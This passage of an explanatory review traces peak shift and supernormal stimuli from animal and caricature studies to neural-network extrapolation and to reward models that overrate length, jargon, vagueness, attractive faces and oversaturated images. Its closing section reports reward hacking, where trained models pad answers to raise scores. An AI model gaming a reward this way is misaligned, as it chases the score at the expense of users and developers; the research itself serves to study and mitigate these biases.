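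Familiarity can also outweigh exaggeration. In a 1991 experiment by Nosofsky, people preferred less extreme items they had seen often to more extreme ones they had never seen. In Lee and Livesey's study, people who had a reliable rule classified extreme pictures accurately but gave them low typicality ratings. Learning to tell two categories apart evidently does not automatically produce a preference for caricatures.

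### Whether art exploits peak shift

The boldest application of peak shift to people is Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein's 1999 proposal that "all art is caricature". They argued that an artist exaggerates what is distinctive about a subject, which activates the viewer's brain more strongly than the subject itself would.

Ramachandran's later article for Scientific American illustrates the idea with a cartoon of Richard Nixon. The cartoonist in effect subtracts the average male face from Nixon's and exaggerates the difference. Ramachandran compares this to a rat that gets cheese for choosing a rectangle over a square and then prefers a longer, thinner rectangle. The rat has supposedly learned "rectangularity itself", so a more rectangular shape is always better.

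A 1999 commentary, *Peak shift, prototypicality and aesthetic preference*, objected that the rat would probably not show a peak shift, because the effect requires S+ and S− to be very similar. It gives the example of a rat trained with a 1000 Hz tone as S+, which should show a shift to perhaps 1010 Hz if S− is 950 Hz, but no shift if S− is 500 Hz. Spence's theory implies this, but the evidence is mixed. Hanson's pigeons showed a shift with an S− 40 nm from S+, and Lee and colleagues found larger shifts after easier discriminations. The commentary treats the objection as minor.

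A bigger problem is that a rat that has learned "rectangularity" has learned a relation. Its preference should keep increasing with exaggeration, unlike that of Hanson's pigeons, so the classic peak-shift experiments give little support to the idea that more exaggeration is always better. It is also doubtful that there is an S−. For the cartoon of Nixon, it would have to be the average male face, but nobody has learned to avoid average faces, and people often find them attractive.

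Later writers on art have mostly left out the S−. *A Theoretical Framework for How We Learn Aesthetic Values* (2020) describes the peak-shift hypothesis as the idea that exaggerating a feature that normally signals value makes an object even more valuable. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* (2022) compares art to chocolate, which makers adjust to deliver more sugar and fat than natural foods do. Both ideas could be true, but they only require that reward increases with some feature, which may happen without discrimination training.

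The most direct test of Ramachandran and Hirstein's proposal measured liking for caricatures and peak shift in the same people (Anderson and Livingstone, 2024, *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces*). The researchers used photographs of 20 celebrities taken between 1950 and 1980. With a computer, they exaggerated or reduced each face's differences from the average for people of the same sex and similar age. The 36 participants saw two versions of a face at a time and chose the more appealing portrayal of the person.

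Caricatures were less appealing than the originals, and their appeal fell steadily as the exaggeration increased. When features were 30 per cent further from the average than in the original, people chose the caricature over the original 31 per cent of the time. Familiarity with the celebrity made no significant difference. People also rated these caricatures as less artistic than the originals. In a pilot study with 17 other people and faces of non-celebrities, appeal again fell as exaggeration increased.

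This is strong evidence against the view that exaggerating a face generally makes it more attractive. It leaves open whether exaggeration works in paintings, which viewers do not expect to look biologically plausible. It is also compatible with evidence that caricatures can be easier to recognise, since a picture can be a striking likeness without being pleasant to look at. However, Anderson and Livingstone cite one finding that suggests portraits do not work like caricatures. Artists tend to make eyes rounder than normal and the lower face less round, whereas a caricaturist would make narrow eyes narrower.

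The same participants also did a peak-shift experiment with rectangles. S− was 1.5 times as wide as high, and S+ was slightly wider. After ten presentations of each, with feedback, participants judged which of 11 shapes matched S+. They then repeated the task with S+ and S− swapped. A person's peak shift was the sum of the shifts in the two tasks. The average was 0.20 of a step between neighbouring test shapes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.99, so the experiment did not establish a peak shift.

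The size of a person's shift also did not predict how much they liked caricatures (correlation −0.05, confidence interval −0.38 to 0.28). Anderson and Livingstone acknowledge that the absence of a peak shift makes this result hard to interpret. The training may have been too difficult. The two rectangles differed in proportion by no more than about 13 per cent, and in a separate task the same people needed a difference of about 12 per cent, on average, to judge reliably which of two rectangles was relatively wider. Many of them may never have learned to tell S+ from S−, and would then have had no peak shift to compare with their liking for caricatures.

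## Whether trained neural networks prefer inputs beyond their examples

Experiments on simulated learners mostly avoid two weaknesses of the evidence from animals and people. Researchers who train a neural network can know every example it received, so they don't have to guess the S−. They can also check that the network learned the discrimination before testing it on something more extreme.

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Training changes the weights until the outputs are about right for the training examples. A network "prefers" one input to another only in the sense that its output is higher for the first.

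### Long tails on a small grid

In 1993 the zoologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used a small neural network to explain why the males of some species have extravagant ornaments. Under the usual explanations, a female gains something by choosing an ornamented male, such as attractive sons or a mate strong enough to bear the burden. Enquist and Arak suggested that her preference could instead be a side effect of learning to recognise her own species.

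*Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology* (Kamo, 2000) describes a network with an artificial retina of six by six cells. Every cell sent its signal to ten intermediate units, which fed a single output unit whose activity represented a female bird's response. The images were simple bird shapes made of filled cells. A bird with a tail two cells long was a male of the right species (S+), and a bird with a tail one cell long was a male of the wrong species (S−).

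Enquist and Arak trained the network with a procedure that mimics natural selection, according to *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, a report in the magazine Down To Earth. Such procedures copy a network with small random changes to its weights, keep the copies that discriminate best, and repeat.

After training, the network responded more strongly to birds with longer tails than any in its training examples. Enquist and Arak concluded that recognition systems inevitably have biases like this one, and that males evolve to exploit them. In their simulations, tails evolved to be longer even when a long tail made survival harder.

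Kamo describes the result as a peak shift, but also reports that the average response was always higher for a longer tail. If so, the shift was open-ended, which would be unsurprising because a longer tail fills more cells, making tail length on this grid close to an intensity dimension. A network that had learned only that the right species fills more cells than the wrong one would respond more strongly with each extra cell of tail.

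### Whether the result holds up

In 1995 the biologists Dawkins and Guilford objected that such simple networks may not behave like the recognition systems of real animals, and that their response to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel either peak shift or supernormal responses. They accepted that more sophisticated networks capture known properties of vision. The objection seems partly justified here, because an open-ended response to tail length differs from the response of Hanson's pigeons.

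Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa trained networks of the same design and found no supernormal response. In each generation, 20 networks each received 150 images. Fifty showed the right species, 50 the wrong one, and 50 came from a fixed set of 20 random patterns. A network gained a point for accepting the right species and lost one for accepting anything else. The ten best networks each produced two copies, with random changes to some weights, and the process ran for 10,000 generations.

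By the end, the networks accepted the right species 98.1 per cent of the time and the wrong species 2.6 per cent. They also accepted birds with a tail three cells long quite often, but significantly less often than birds with a tail of two cells. To check for a shift smaller than one cell, Kamo's team then filled the last cell of the tail with grey to represent in-between lengths. The networks still responded most strongly to a tail of two cells.

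The choice of random patterns mattered. Kamo's team used patterns with five to eight filled cells, so that a network could not succeed by responding to their number. When they used patterns with only two filled cells, the networks accepted a bird with extra-long wings nearly as often as the right species, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result, the closest they came to Enquist and Arak's, would be expected if the number of filled cells had become a useful cue.

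Kamo concludes that Enquist and Arak's result was "completely wrong", probably because they had not trained their networks fully, but this conclusion is too strong. Enquist and Arak did not describe their training in enough detail for anyone to repeat it exactly, so the failure to reproduce their result shows only that the bias is avoidable. The acceptance rate of 98.1 per cent also left almost no room for a longer tail to be accepted more often, although this does not explain why it was accepted less often.

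Kamo's own explanation is also odd, because it combines attraction and avoidance as Spence did but treats the result as highest at the correct tail length, S+. That combination normally moves the peak. The peak stays at S+ only if avoidance has already levelled off there.

In another chapter of the same thesis, Kamo simulated signals that evolved over many generations, while the networks receiving them started afresh each generation and learned during their own lifetimes. The signals became more exaggerated than when the networks inherited their weights. A learner with limited training may be more susceptible to exaggerated signals than one that selection has refined over thousands of generations. Terrace's contested finding about long training in pigeons is consistent with this.

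A second model from Enquist and Arak was just as sensitive to its set-up. In 1994 they reported that networks trained to recognise a coloured pattern in any position or orientation came to favour symmetrical patterns. Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, got the same result when they copied the procedure, which rotated the patterns only in steps of 90 degrees. When they used steps of 22.5 degrees, which are closer to how objects turn in the world, the patterns evolved to be more uniform and boldly coloured. Even patterns that began perfectly symmetrical lost their symmetry. So the networks preferred uniformity, and the coarse rotation had made this look like a preference for symmetry.

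Bullock and Cliff measured boldness by how close the red, green and blue in a pattern were to fully on or fully off, so the bold colours the networks favoured were near the limits of the available range. Which limits they favoured varied from run to run. Part of the preference for colours near the limits may be an artefact, since random changes that would have carried a colour past a limit left it at the limit instead.

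Dawkins and Guilford's objection calls for a comparison with real animals, which the tail model did not include. Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) made one in *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*. They trained networks on the same tasks that experimenters had given to animals, then tested how the networks generalized. The networks reproduced ordinary gradients, peak shift and the effects of intensity. A year later, *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* defended the simpler overlap model, partly on the ground that a neural network gives less intuitive understanding of what to expect.

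The overlap model fails to explain how errorless training affects peak shift. *How training and testing histories affect generalization* reports that a simple network reproduces this effect, as well as the effect of testing in extinction. Its designers built it to explain other findings, so the agreement is more impressive than if they had adjusted it to fit these results.

Such agreement still needs checking against other versions of the same network. Franks and Ruxton (2008) varied the internal settings of a simple network in *How robust are neural network models of stimulus generalization?* and found that some combinations distorted its generalization curves. A modeller who tried only one combination could mistake such a distortion for a fact about animals.

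### A classifier with one feature

Present-day classifiers are far larger than these networks, but a much smaller one shows most clearly where an open-ended shift comes from. Suppose that a classifier must tell S+, at x = 1, from S−, at x = 0, where x is a single feature such as brightness. A logistic classifier multiplies the feature by a weight, adds a fixed number called the bias, and converts the resulting score into a probability. With a weight of 4 and a bias of −2:

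score = 4x − 2

probability of S+ = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

The score is −2 at S− and 2 at S+, which correspond to probabilities of 12 and 88 per cent. At x = 2 the score is 6 and the probability is 99.8 per cent. At x = 10, far beyond anything in training, the score is 38 and the probability differs from 1 by less than one part in ten thousand trillion. The score keeps rising with x because it is a weighted sum, like d(s) in the overlap model.

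The formula gives the correct odds at every value of x if examples of S+ and S− follow bell curves around 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. An input at x = 10 lies 18 standard deviations from the average S+ and 20 from the average S−, so it is overwhelmingly likely to be S+ if it has to be one or the other. The score reflects only this comparison and not the fact that the input looks like neither.

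Adding a negative example on the far side of S+ removes the rising preference, but it also leaves a model with a single weight unable to distinguish S+ from S−. Suppose there is a second S− at x = 2, and all three examples are equally common. A single weight cannot give a high score in the middle and low scores on both sides, so the best fit has a weight of 0 and assigns every input a probability of one third.

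If the classifier also receives x² as an input, its score can follow a curve. The table shows scores for the original classifier and for two with curved scores. One has a second S− at x = 2 and the formula 2 − 4(x − 1)², and the other has a second S− at x = 5 and the formula −2 + 5x − x².

| x | S− at 0 only | S− at 0 and 2 | S− at 0 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 (S+) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
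| 2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | −14 | 4 |
| 5 | 18 | −62 | −2 |
| 10 | 38 | −322 | −52 |

With an S− at equal distances on both sides of S+, the peak stays at S+, as Spence's theory predicts for animals. With the second S− further away, the score peaks at 4.25 for an input of 2.5, then falls. One distant S− is therefore enough to stop the score from rising indefinitely, but the peak is still well beyond S+, where the classifier had no examples.

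### Straight lines beyond the training range

A larger network can bend its output in many places inside the training range. The best-known results about outputs outside that range date from 2019 and 2020 and concern networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight pieces joined at a corner. A network of many ReLUs has a graph with many straight pieces, and beyond the last corner its output continues in a straight line.

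That line can also slope downwards. Two ReLUs can produce the score 2 − 4|x − 1|, which gives −2, 2 and −2 at x = 0, 1 and 2, as the task with two S− examples requires, but falls to −34 at x = 10. A network of this kind continues the slope it had at the edge of its examples, so it shows an open-ended shift only if that slope was upwards.

Along any direction from the origin, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes a straight line, but that could happen far from the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line soon, with the remaining difference in slope shrinking in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps to minimise squared error.

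Real networks do not meet those conditions, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary ones on curved functions. They varied the depth, width, learning rate and number of examples per training step. In every case, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the network's output outside the training range. The networks therefore failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond the training range, however well they had matched those functions within it.

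The networks did extrapolate linear functions correctly when the training examples covered every direction. The errors were much larger when one feature never varied in training or took only negative values. Xu and colleagues connect this to features that happen to occur together. If every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert, some combinations of animal and background are missing, and the network may extrapolate wrongly. By the same reasoning, it could give its highest camel score to a picture with more sand. Kamo's networks had a similar problem when the number of filled cells became a useful cue.

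*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2019 result, by Hein and colleagues, as showing that ReLU networks can be arbitrarily confident in their predictions far from the training data, because the outermost straight pieces never end. For example, suppose that moving one step outwards raises the score for "dog" by 3 and the score for "cat" by 1. The gap grows by 2 with each step, so ten steps multiply the odds in favour of "dog" by about 485 million. The one-feature classifier behaves the same way on a smaller scale.

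Many current networks use smoother units instead of ReLUs. Rocha and colleagues compared three kinds of unit by training networks with 64 intermediate units to compute x² for values between −3 and 3, then testing them on values between −6 and 6. Within the training range, the correct answer is never more than 9.

The ReLU network extended its last slope. If that slope matches the curve exactly at x = 3, the network follows the line 6x − 9 and gives 27 at x = 6, where the right answer is 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU units, which are standard in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Each GELU unit is flat on one side, but the network combined units facing in opposite directions, so its output kept rising on both sides. It gave about 1,100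 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, where the right answer is 40,000 in both cases.

Rocha and colleagues correctly present these results as failures to match the curve. The results also bear on supernormal responses, because all three networks gave much higher outputs outside the training range than the highest target value inside it. Even the sigmoid network's output levelled off at more than twice that value. But the correct values were already rising at the edge of the range, so the experiment shows a network continuing a trend in its training targets. Discrimination training has no such trend beyond S+, because the targets only label examples as S+ or S−.

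In 14 of 15 GELU networks with different widths and random starting weights, the output kept rising on both sides. In the other, which fitted the curve badly, the output returned to a constant on one side.

More training data does not necessarily improve predictions outside the training range. When Rocha and colleagues raised the number of training points from 5 to 150 for a small ReLU network, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the corners moved to better places. The extra points gave no information about what lies outside. Agreement between several networks is a weak safeguard too. In another of their experiments, on a wave-like pattern, groups of networks made confident but wrong predictions for distant points where the exact rule would have given the right answer.

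### Drifting back to a constant

In many networks, however, predictions often drift towards a single value as inputs become less like the training data, as Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. That value is usually close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess matches how common each category was in training. If a fifth of the training examples were S+, the predicted probability of S+ drifts towards 20 per cent.

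Kang and colleagues tested this with eight datasets, most of them images and one of product reviews. Their networks included convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. They trained some classifiers on photographs and tested them on sketches or artworks of the same objects. They tested others on increasingly rotated digits or increasingly noisy pictures. To measure how unfamiliar the inputs were, they trained a separate small model to distinguish them from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the classifiers' predictions came to the constant.

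The effect did not depend on how the researchers scored errors in training. In one version, networks predicted a reward of 1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess would earn −3.5 on average (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4), which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. A network that drifts towards the constant prediction therefore abstains, even though it was not specifically trained to be cautious.

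Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the signals inside the networks. A layer's weights respond mainly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases. In the trained networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the constant. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. Images optimized to excite a network are also a separate case, because researchers find them by searching over many possible inputs.

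### Which to expect

Rocha and colleagues expect each set of results to hold in a different setting, which would explain why a classifier's confidence rises with more extreme inputs in one set and falls in the other. They expect outputs to keep growing in networks that predict an unrestricted number and do not normalize their internal signals, such as the ones they trained on x². They expect outputs to return to a constant when the input has many dimensions, when normalization keeps the signals within bounds, or when the output is a set of probabilities.

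The last condition is the least convincing. A probability cannot exceed 1, but it can stay close to 1 however extreme the input becomes, as it does in the one-feature classifier and in Hein and colleagues' result. Bounding the output therefore does not make a classifier return to its starting guess.

Normalization does more to limit the preference for exaggerated inputs. A simple version divides a pattern of signals by its overall length, so doubling every signal has no effect. Suppose a layer receives the pattern (x, 1) and the score is the first number after this division. The score is 0.71 when x is 1, 0.89 when x is 2 and 0.995 when x is 10. It keeps rising with x but never passes 1, so further exaggeration adds little.

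The direction in which an input changes probably matters as much as the network's design. Turning a digit on its side or adding noise to a picture makes it a worse example of its category, whereas a supernormal stimulus exaggerates what sets the category apart. Kang and colleagues attribute their results to unfamiliar inputs matching the weights poorly and so producing weak signals. But an input that exaggerates the feature the weights respond to should match them well and produce a strong signal. If that is right, their results are little evidence about exaggerated inputs, and a classifier could be unsure about a noisy picture of a dog but very sure about a caricature of one.

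In animals, the shape of the gradient depends on whether the stimuli form an intensity dimension or a rearrangement dimension. In a classifier, too, the same two examples can produce an open-ended or a bounded shift, depending on how it receives the feature. Suppose that, instead of the number x, the classifier receives the activity of two detectors, one tuned to S+ at x = 1 and one to S− at x = 0. Each responds in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. To get the same scores as before at the two training examples, the formula must be:

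score = 5.08 × [exp(−(x − 1)² / 2) − exp(−x² / 2)]

| x | Score when the input is one number | Score when the input is two tuned detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (S−) | −2 | −2.0 |
| 1 (S+) | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 38 | 0.0 |

With tuned detectors, but the same examples and type of classifier, the score peaks a little beyond x = 1.5 and then drops to 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent. This is a bounded shift followed by a return to the constant, which is 50 per cent because half the training examples were S+. So a network whose predictions return to a constant far away may still show a peak shift close to S+. Kang and colleagues did not look for one.

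### A direct test

Testing whether a particular network prefers inputs beyond its examples requires an experiment much like Hanson's. The researcher trains the network on S+ and S− examples that differ in one feature and are otherwise the same on average, then measures its output at many values of that feature, including values well past S+.

| Result | Just beyond S+ | Far beyond S+ |
|---|---|---|
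| No shift | Lower than at S+ | Lower still, or back at the constant |
| Bounded shift | Higher than at S+ | Lower than at the peak |
| Open-ended shift | Higher than at S+ | Higher still, to the end of the tested range |
| Return to a constant | Higher or lower than at S+ | Close to the share of S+ in training |

The 2019 review *Endless forms of sexual selection* also distinguishes an area shift, in which the learner responds more on the side away from S− but the peak need not move. A researcher who recorded only the peak's location would miss this shift.

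The researcher should record the raw score in such a test as well as the probability. In the one-feature classifier, the probability is 99.8 per cent at x = 2 and practically 100 per cent at x = 10, so a graph of probabilities would look flat even though the score rises from 6 to 38. Using S+ for only a fifth of the training examples would also help to distinguish a network that returned to the constant, which would settle at 20 per cent, from one that treated extreme inputs as S−, which would continue towards zero.

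Comparison groups matter for networks as they do for animals. Swapping S+ and S− should reverse the direction of any shift. If it does not, the network probably responds more to strong inputs, whichever example was S+. Placing an S− on each side of S+ should keep the peak at S+. Networks with different random starting weights can extrapolate differently, as the one exceptional GELU network did, so researchers should look at each network's gradient separately. Averaging the gradients could create a false peak, as it may have done with Lee's human participants.

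Biologists and psychologists have run versions of this test on small networks, with different results. Ghirlanda and Enquist's networks reproduced the peak shifts seen in animals, while Kamo's networks responded most strongly to the tail length they were trained on. Johnson and McLaren's network produced either bounded or open-ended gradients, depending on its attention setting. Rocha and colleagues used units found in current models, but their networks had a single intermediate layer and learned a numerical curve, so the results cannot show what a large classifier does after discrimination training.

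Experimenters who use a large network already trained on millions of pictures face the same problem that ethologists had with plovers. The network's earlier training may have included extreme values of the feature, perhaps in examples of another category, and these could act as an S− on the far side of S+. Those examples might then keep the shift bounded when it would otherwise be open-ended. Researchers can avoid this by training a network from scratch or by using a feature they have checked is missing from the earlier data.

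## Whether reward models favour exaggerated answers and images

Developers train reward models on pairs of answers or pictures made for the same request, with a record of which one a person or another AI model preferred. The preferred output is something like an S+, and the other an S−. If the findings from animals carry over, a reward model should give its highest scores to outputs that exaggerate whatever set the preferred ones apart.

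### How training on pairs works

Reward models commonly use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the predicted probability that people prefer A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a quantity called the loss. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give the usual version:

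loss = −log P(preferred output beats rejected output)

When the two scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives 88 per cent and a loss of 0.13, and a gap of 4 gives 98 per cent and a loss of 0.02. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap on a pair always reduces the loss.

But the loss doesn't indicate when more of a good feature becomes too much. Suppose two answers differ only in that the preferred answer gives two examples and the rejected answer gives one. The table shows two scoring rules that a reward model could learn from this pair, where x is the number of examples.

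| Examples in the answer | Score if the rule is 2x | Score if the rule is 5x − x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rejected) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 (preferred) | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | −50 |

Both rules put the preferred answer 2 points ahead, so they have the same loss. But 2x gives an open-ended shift, in which an answer with ten examples scores higher than everything in the table, while 5x − x² gives a bounded shift that peaks between two and three examples. The reward model may end up closer to either rule, depending on how its network extrapolates.

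If people also preferred two examples to five, that pair would distinguish the two rules, because the loss on it would be 6.0 under the rule 2x and 0.002 under the other. So a reward model can learn that too much of a feature is bad, but only if its training data include outputs that lost for that reason. Those outputs would play the same role as an S− on the far side of S+.

### Where the comparison with S+ and S− breaks down

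Hanson's lights differed only in wavelength, whereas two answers to the same question differ in length, tone, layout, accuracy and much else. A reward model can use any of these differences to predict which answer people preferred. A study by He and colleagues trained language models to name the features behind a reward model's choices. The researchers tested each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Only 38 to 48 per cent of the suggestions changed the score as expected in both tests, depending on the models involved. Some failures may have come from clumsy rewriting, but it is evidently hard to tell which difference a reward model has learned from.

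The preferred answer is also good only relative to the rejected one. Both may be bad, and the preferred answer could lose to a third. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predicted preferences. Hanson's pigeons, by contrast, got food for pecking at 550 nm, whatever other lights they saw.

People may prefer a quality in one pair of answers and reject it in another. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train several widely used reward models. When only one answer was laid out as a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time.

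Disagreement of this kind limits the gap between two answers' scores. If a reward model's only input were which of the two had a list, the loss would be lowest with a gap of log(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64. For jargon, the best gap would be only 0.18. This limits how strongly the reward model favours an answer with jargon over one without, but doesn't settle whether a lot of jargon should score higher than a little.

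*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that how much a feature counted in people's ratings of AI answers depended on the kind of request. So a developer can't fix the problem by choosing one ideal length or amount of detail.

### Scores that rise further than people want

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models favour five features more than people do: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference.

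The four reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs on average. They disagreed most often on jargon and vagueness, at over half of the pairs, and chose the jargon-filled and vague answers much more often than people did. They also strongly preferred lists, but people liked lists about as much. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. Three chatbots acting as judges chose flattering answers 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

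On average across the five features, people slightly favoured answers with less of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 between having more of it and being chosen), while reward models moderately favoured answers with more (+0.36). The training pairs may partly explain this difference. Annotators slightly preferred jargon in those pairs, and this preference seems to have become much stronger in the reward models. The reward models' preference for vague answers is harder to trace to the training pairs, because vagueness was related to people's choices there in about the same way as in the experiment.

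The researchers then trained the reward models further on counterexamples, which they made by taking pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and inserting it into the rejected answer. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The models did about as well as before on a general test of quality.

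This supports the idea that the reward models' training data had lacked examples in which answers with these features were rejected. But the counterexamples put the feature only in the rejected answer, which trains a reward model to prefer less of it rather than the right amount. This probably explains why the results got worse for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not overvalued before.

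The experiment compared only two levels of each feature, so it cannot show whether adding more jargon would keep raising the score or start to lower it. The strengthened answers may also have contained no more jargon than some answers in the training data.

### Length by degrees

Length is the easiest feature to study across a wide range of values. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on 30,000 pairs of chatbot answers and fitted a curve relating score to length. The score rose in nearly a straight line up to about 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Beyond that, the curve was much flatter, and in some cases the score fell slightly.

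This counts against an open-ended rise, at least within the range of lengths in the data. But the researchers compared different answers instead of lengthening the same one. The longer answers may have been worse in other ways, which would have hidden a continuing preference for length.

The same reward models did rely too much on length. In the test data, people preferred the longer answer in 58 per cent of pairs. One reward model picked the preferred answer in 81 per cent of those pairs, but in only 57 per cent of the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. The other model scored 81 and 48 per cent, so it did slightly worse than guessing when people preferred the shorter answer.

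Newer reward models differ in whether they favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on maths problems with one correct and one incorrect answer, where one answer was wordy and the other concise. An older reward model chose correctly 83.7 per cent of the time when the correct answer was wordy and 49.5 per cent when it was concise. Four newer reward models were all more accurate when the correct answer was concise. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 requests. It picked the longest answer 30.8 per cent of the time, more than the 20 per cent expected by chance, but it picked a shorter one in most cases.

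*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that people's ratings were also associated with length, more strongly than with any other feature it measured, even though the survey had not asked about length as a priority. A reward model that favours long answers may therefore be reproducing its judges' preferences accurately. Only comparing its scores with people's ratings at each length could show where it favours length more than they do.

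### Faces, colour and detail

Image generators offer a better test, because researchers can change one visual feature in small steps. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 100 pictures of faces along 40 attributes, such as age, nose shape and attractiveness, changing each attribute by four random amounts, and scored all 16,000 results. They tested five reward models trained on human preferences. In four of them, attractiveness was the attribute most closely correlated with the score, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68. Two other scoring models, not trained on such preferences, showed no similar pattern.

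The score tended to rise with attractiveness, but the correlations can't distinguish a steady rise from one that levels off. They also don't show that the reward models went beyond their training, because the models may simply have learned a human bias toward attractive faces. In a separate experiment, 47 people ranked faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, they ranked the faces they found more attractive higher, including when told to judge only image quality.

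Optimizing the score increased the bias beyond what users would want. Mannering and colleagues asked image generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted the random starting point of each picture to raise its score. A separate classifier rated the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1, and the average for one generator rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The reward model should have penalized these pictures for not matching the request, but it scored them higher. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the same optimization method made pictures more sexualized.

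The closest thing to a generalization gradient comes from a setting called the guidance scale. At each step, many image generators make one prediction with the user's request and another without it, then exaggerate the difference:

final prediction = without request + ω × (with request − without request)

When the guidance scale ω is 1, the generator uses the prediction it makes with the request. Higher values move the result beyond that prediction, further from the one made without the request. The guidance formula has the same form as the line through s− and s+ in Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model. It also resembles Ramachandran's account of the Nixon cartoon, in which the artist exaggerates the ways Nixon's face differs from an average face.

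*Guidance Matters* (2026) varied ω from 5.5 to 20. High values produce oversaturated colours and visible flaws, yet most of the scoring models tested gave higher scores as ω increased. For a picture of an astronaut riding a horse, a widely used reward model called HPSv2 gave these scores:

| Guidance scale | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.45 |
| 10 | 32.23 |
| 15 | 32.57 |
| 20 | 32.60 |

The score was still rising at the last step but had almost levelled off, so a test over a slightly wider range might have found a peak. Part of the increase was also justified, because stronger guidance makes a picture match the request more closely. The researchers suggest that people like bright colours, and that the reward models' training data already included oversaturated pictures. If it did, the high scores are not extrapolation from that data.

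Not all reward models favour more intense images. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) reports that PickScore, another reward model trained on human choices, tends to favour dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours, whereas HPSv2 favours bright light, rich detail and vivid colours. In the same study, an image-editing model trained with HPSv2 produced pictures that were too bright, too detailed and unnaturally vivid. These opposite tendencies could come from differences in the reward models' training pairs, just as swapping S+ and S− reverses a peak shift, but nobody has trained the same reward model on reversed pairs to check.

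Some of the changes that reward models favour don't exaggerate anything in the request. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the user asks for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After training with a newer version of HPSv2, the generator added a person, and the picture still scored highly. The reward model had probably learned that people tend to prefer pictures with people in them, which is a different error from giving a more conical hat a higher score.

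Developers now take precautions against such biases. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of votes. During training, the developers randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images, which should make those features less useful for predicting votes. They combined this model's score with others that penalize unwanted additions and known ways of cheating the reward model.

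### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimization occurs when a developer keeps training a model or selecting its outputs for a higher score from a reward model after the outputs' true quality has begun to fall. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing what its developers want.

Training with a reward can exaggerate the length of answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) trained a small language model with a reward that correlated strongly with length. By step 60 its answers had reached the maximum of 1,024 tokens, and human evaluators marked them down for wordiness. Scoring against a checklist can have a similar effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that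 required something to be present, but length was almost unrelated to whether answers met the criteria that required something to be absent.

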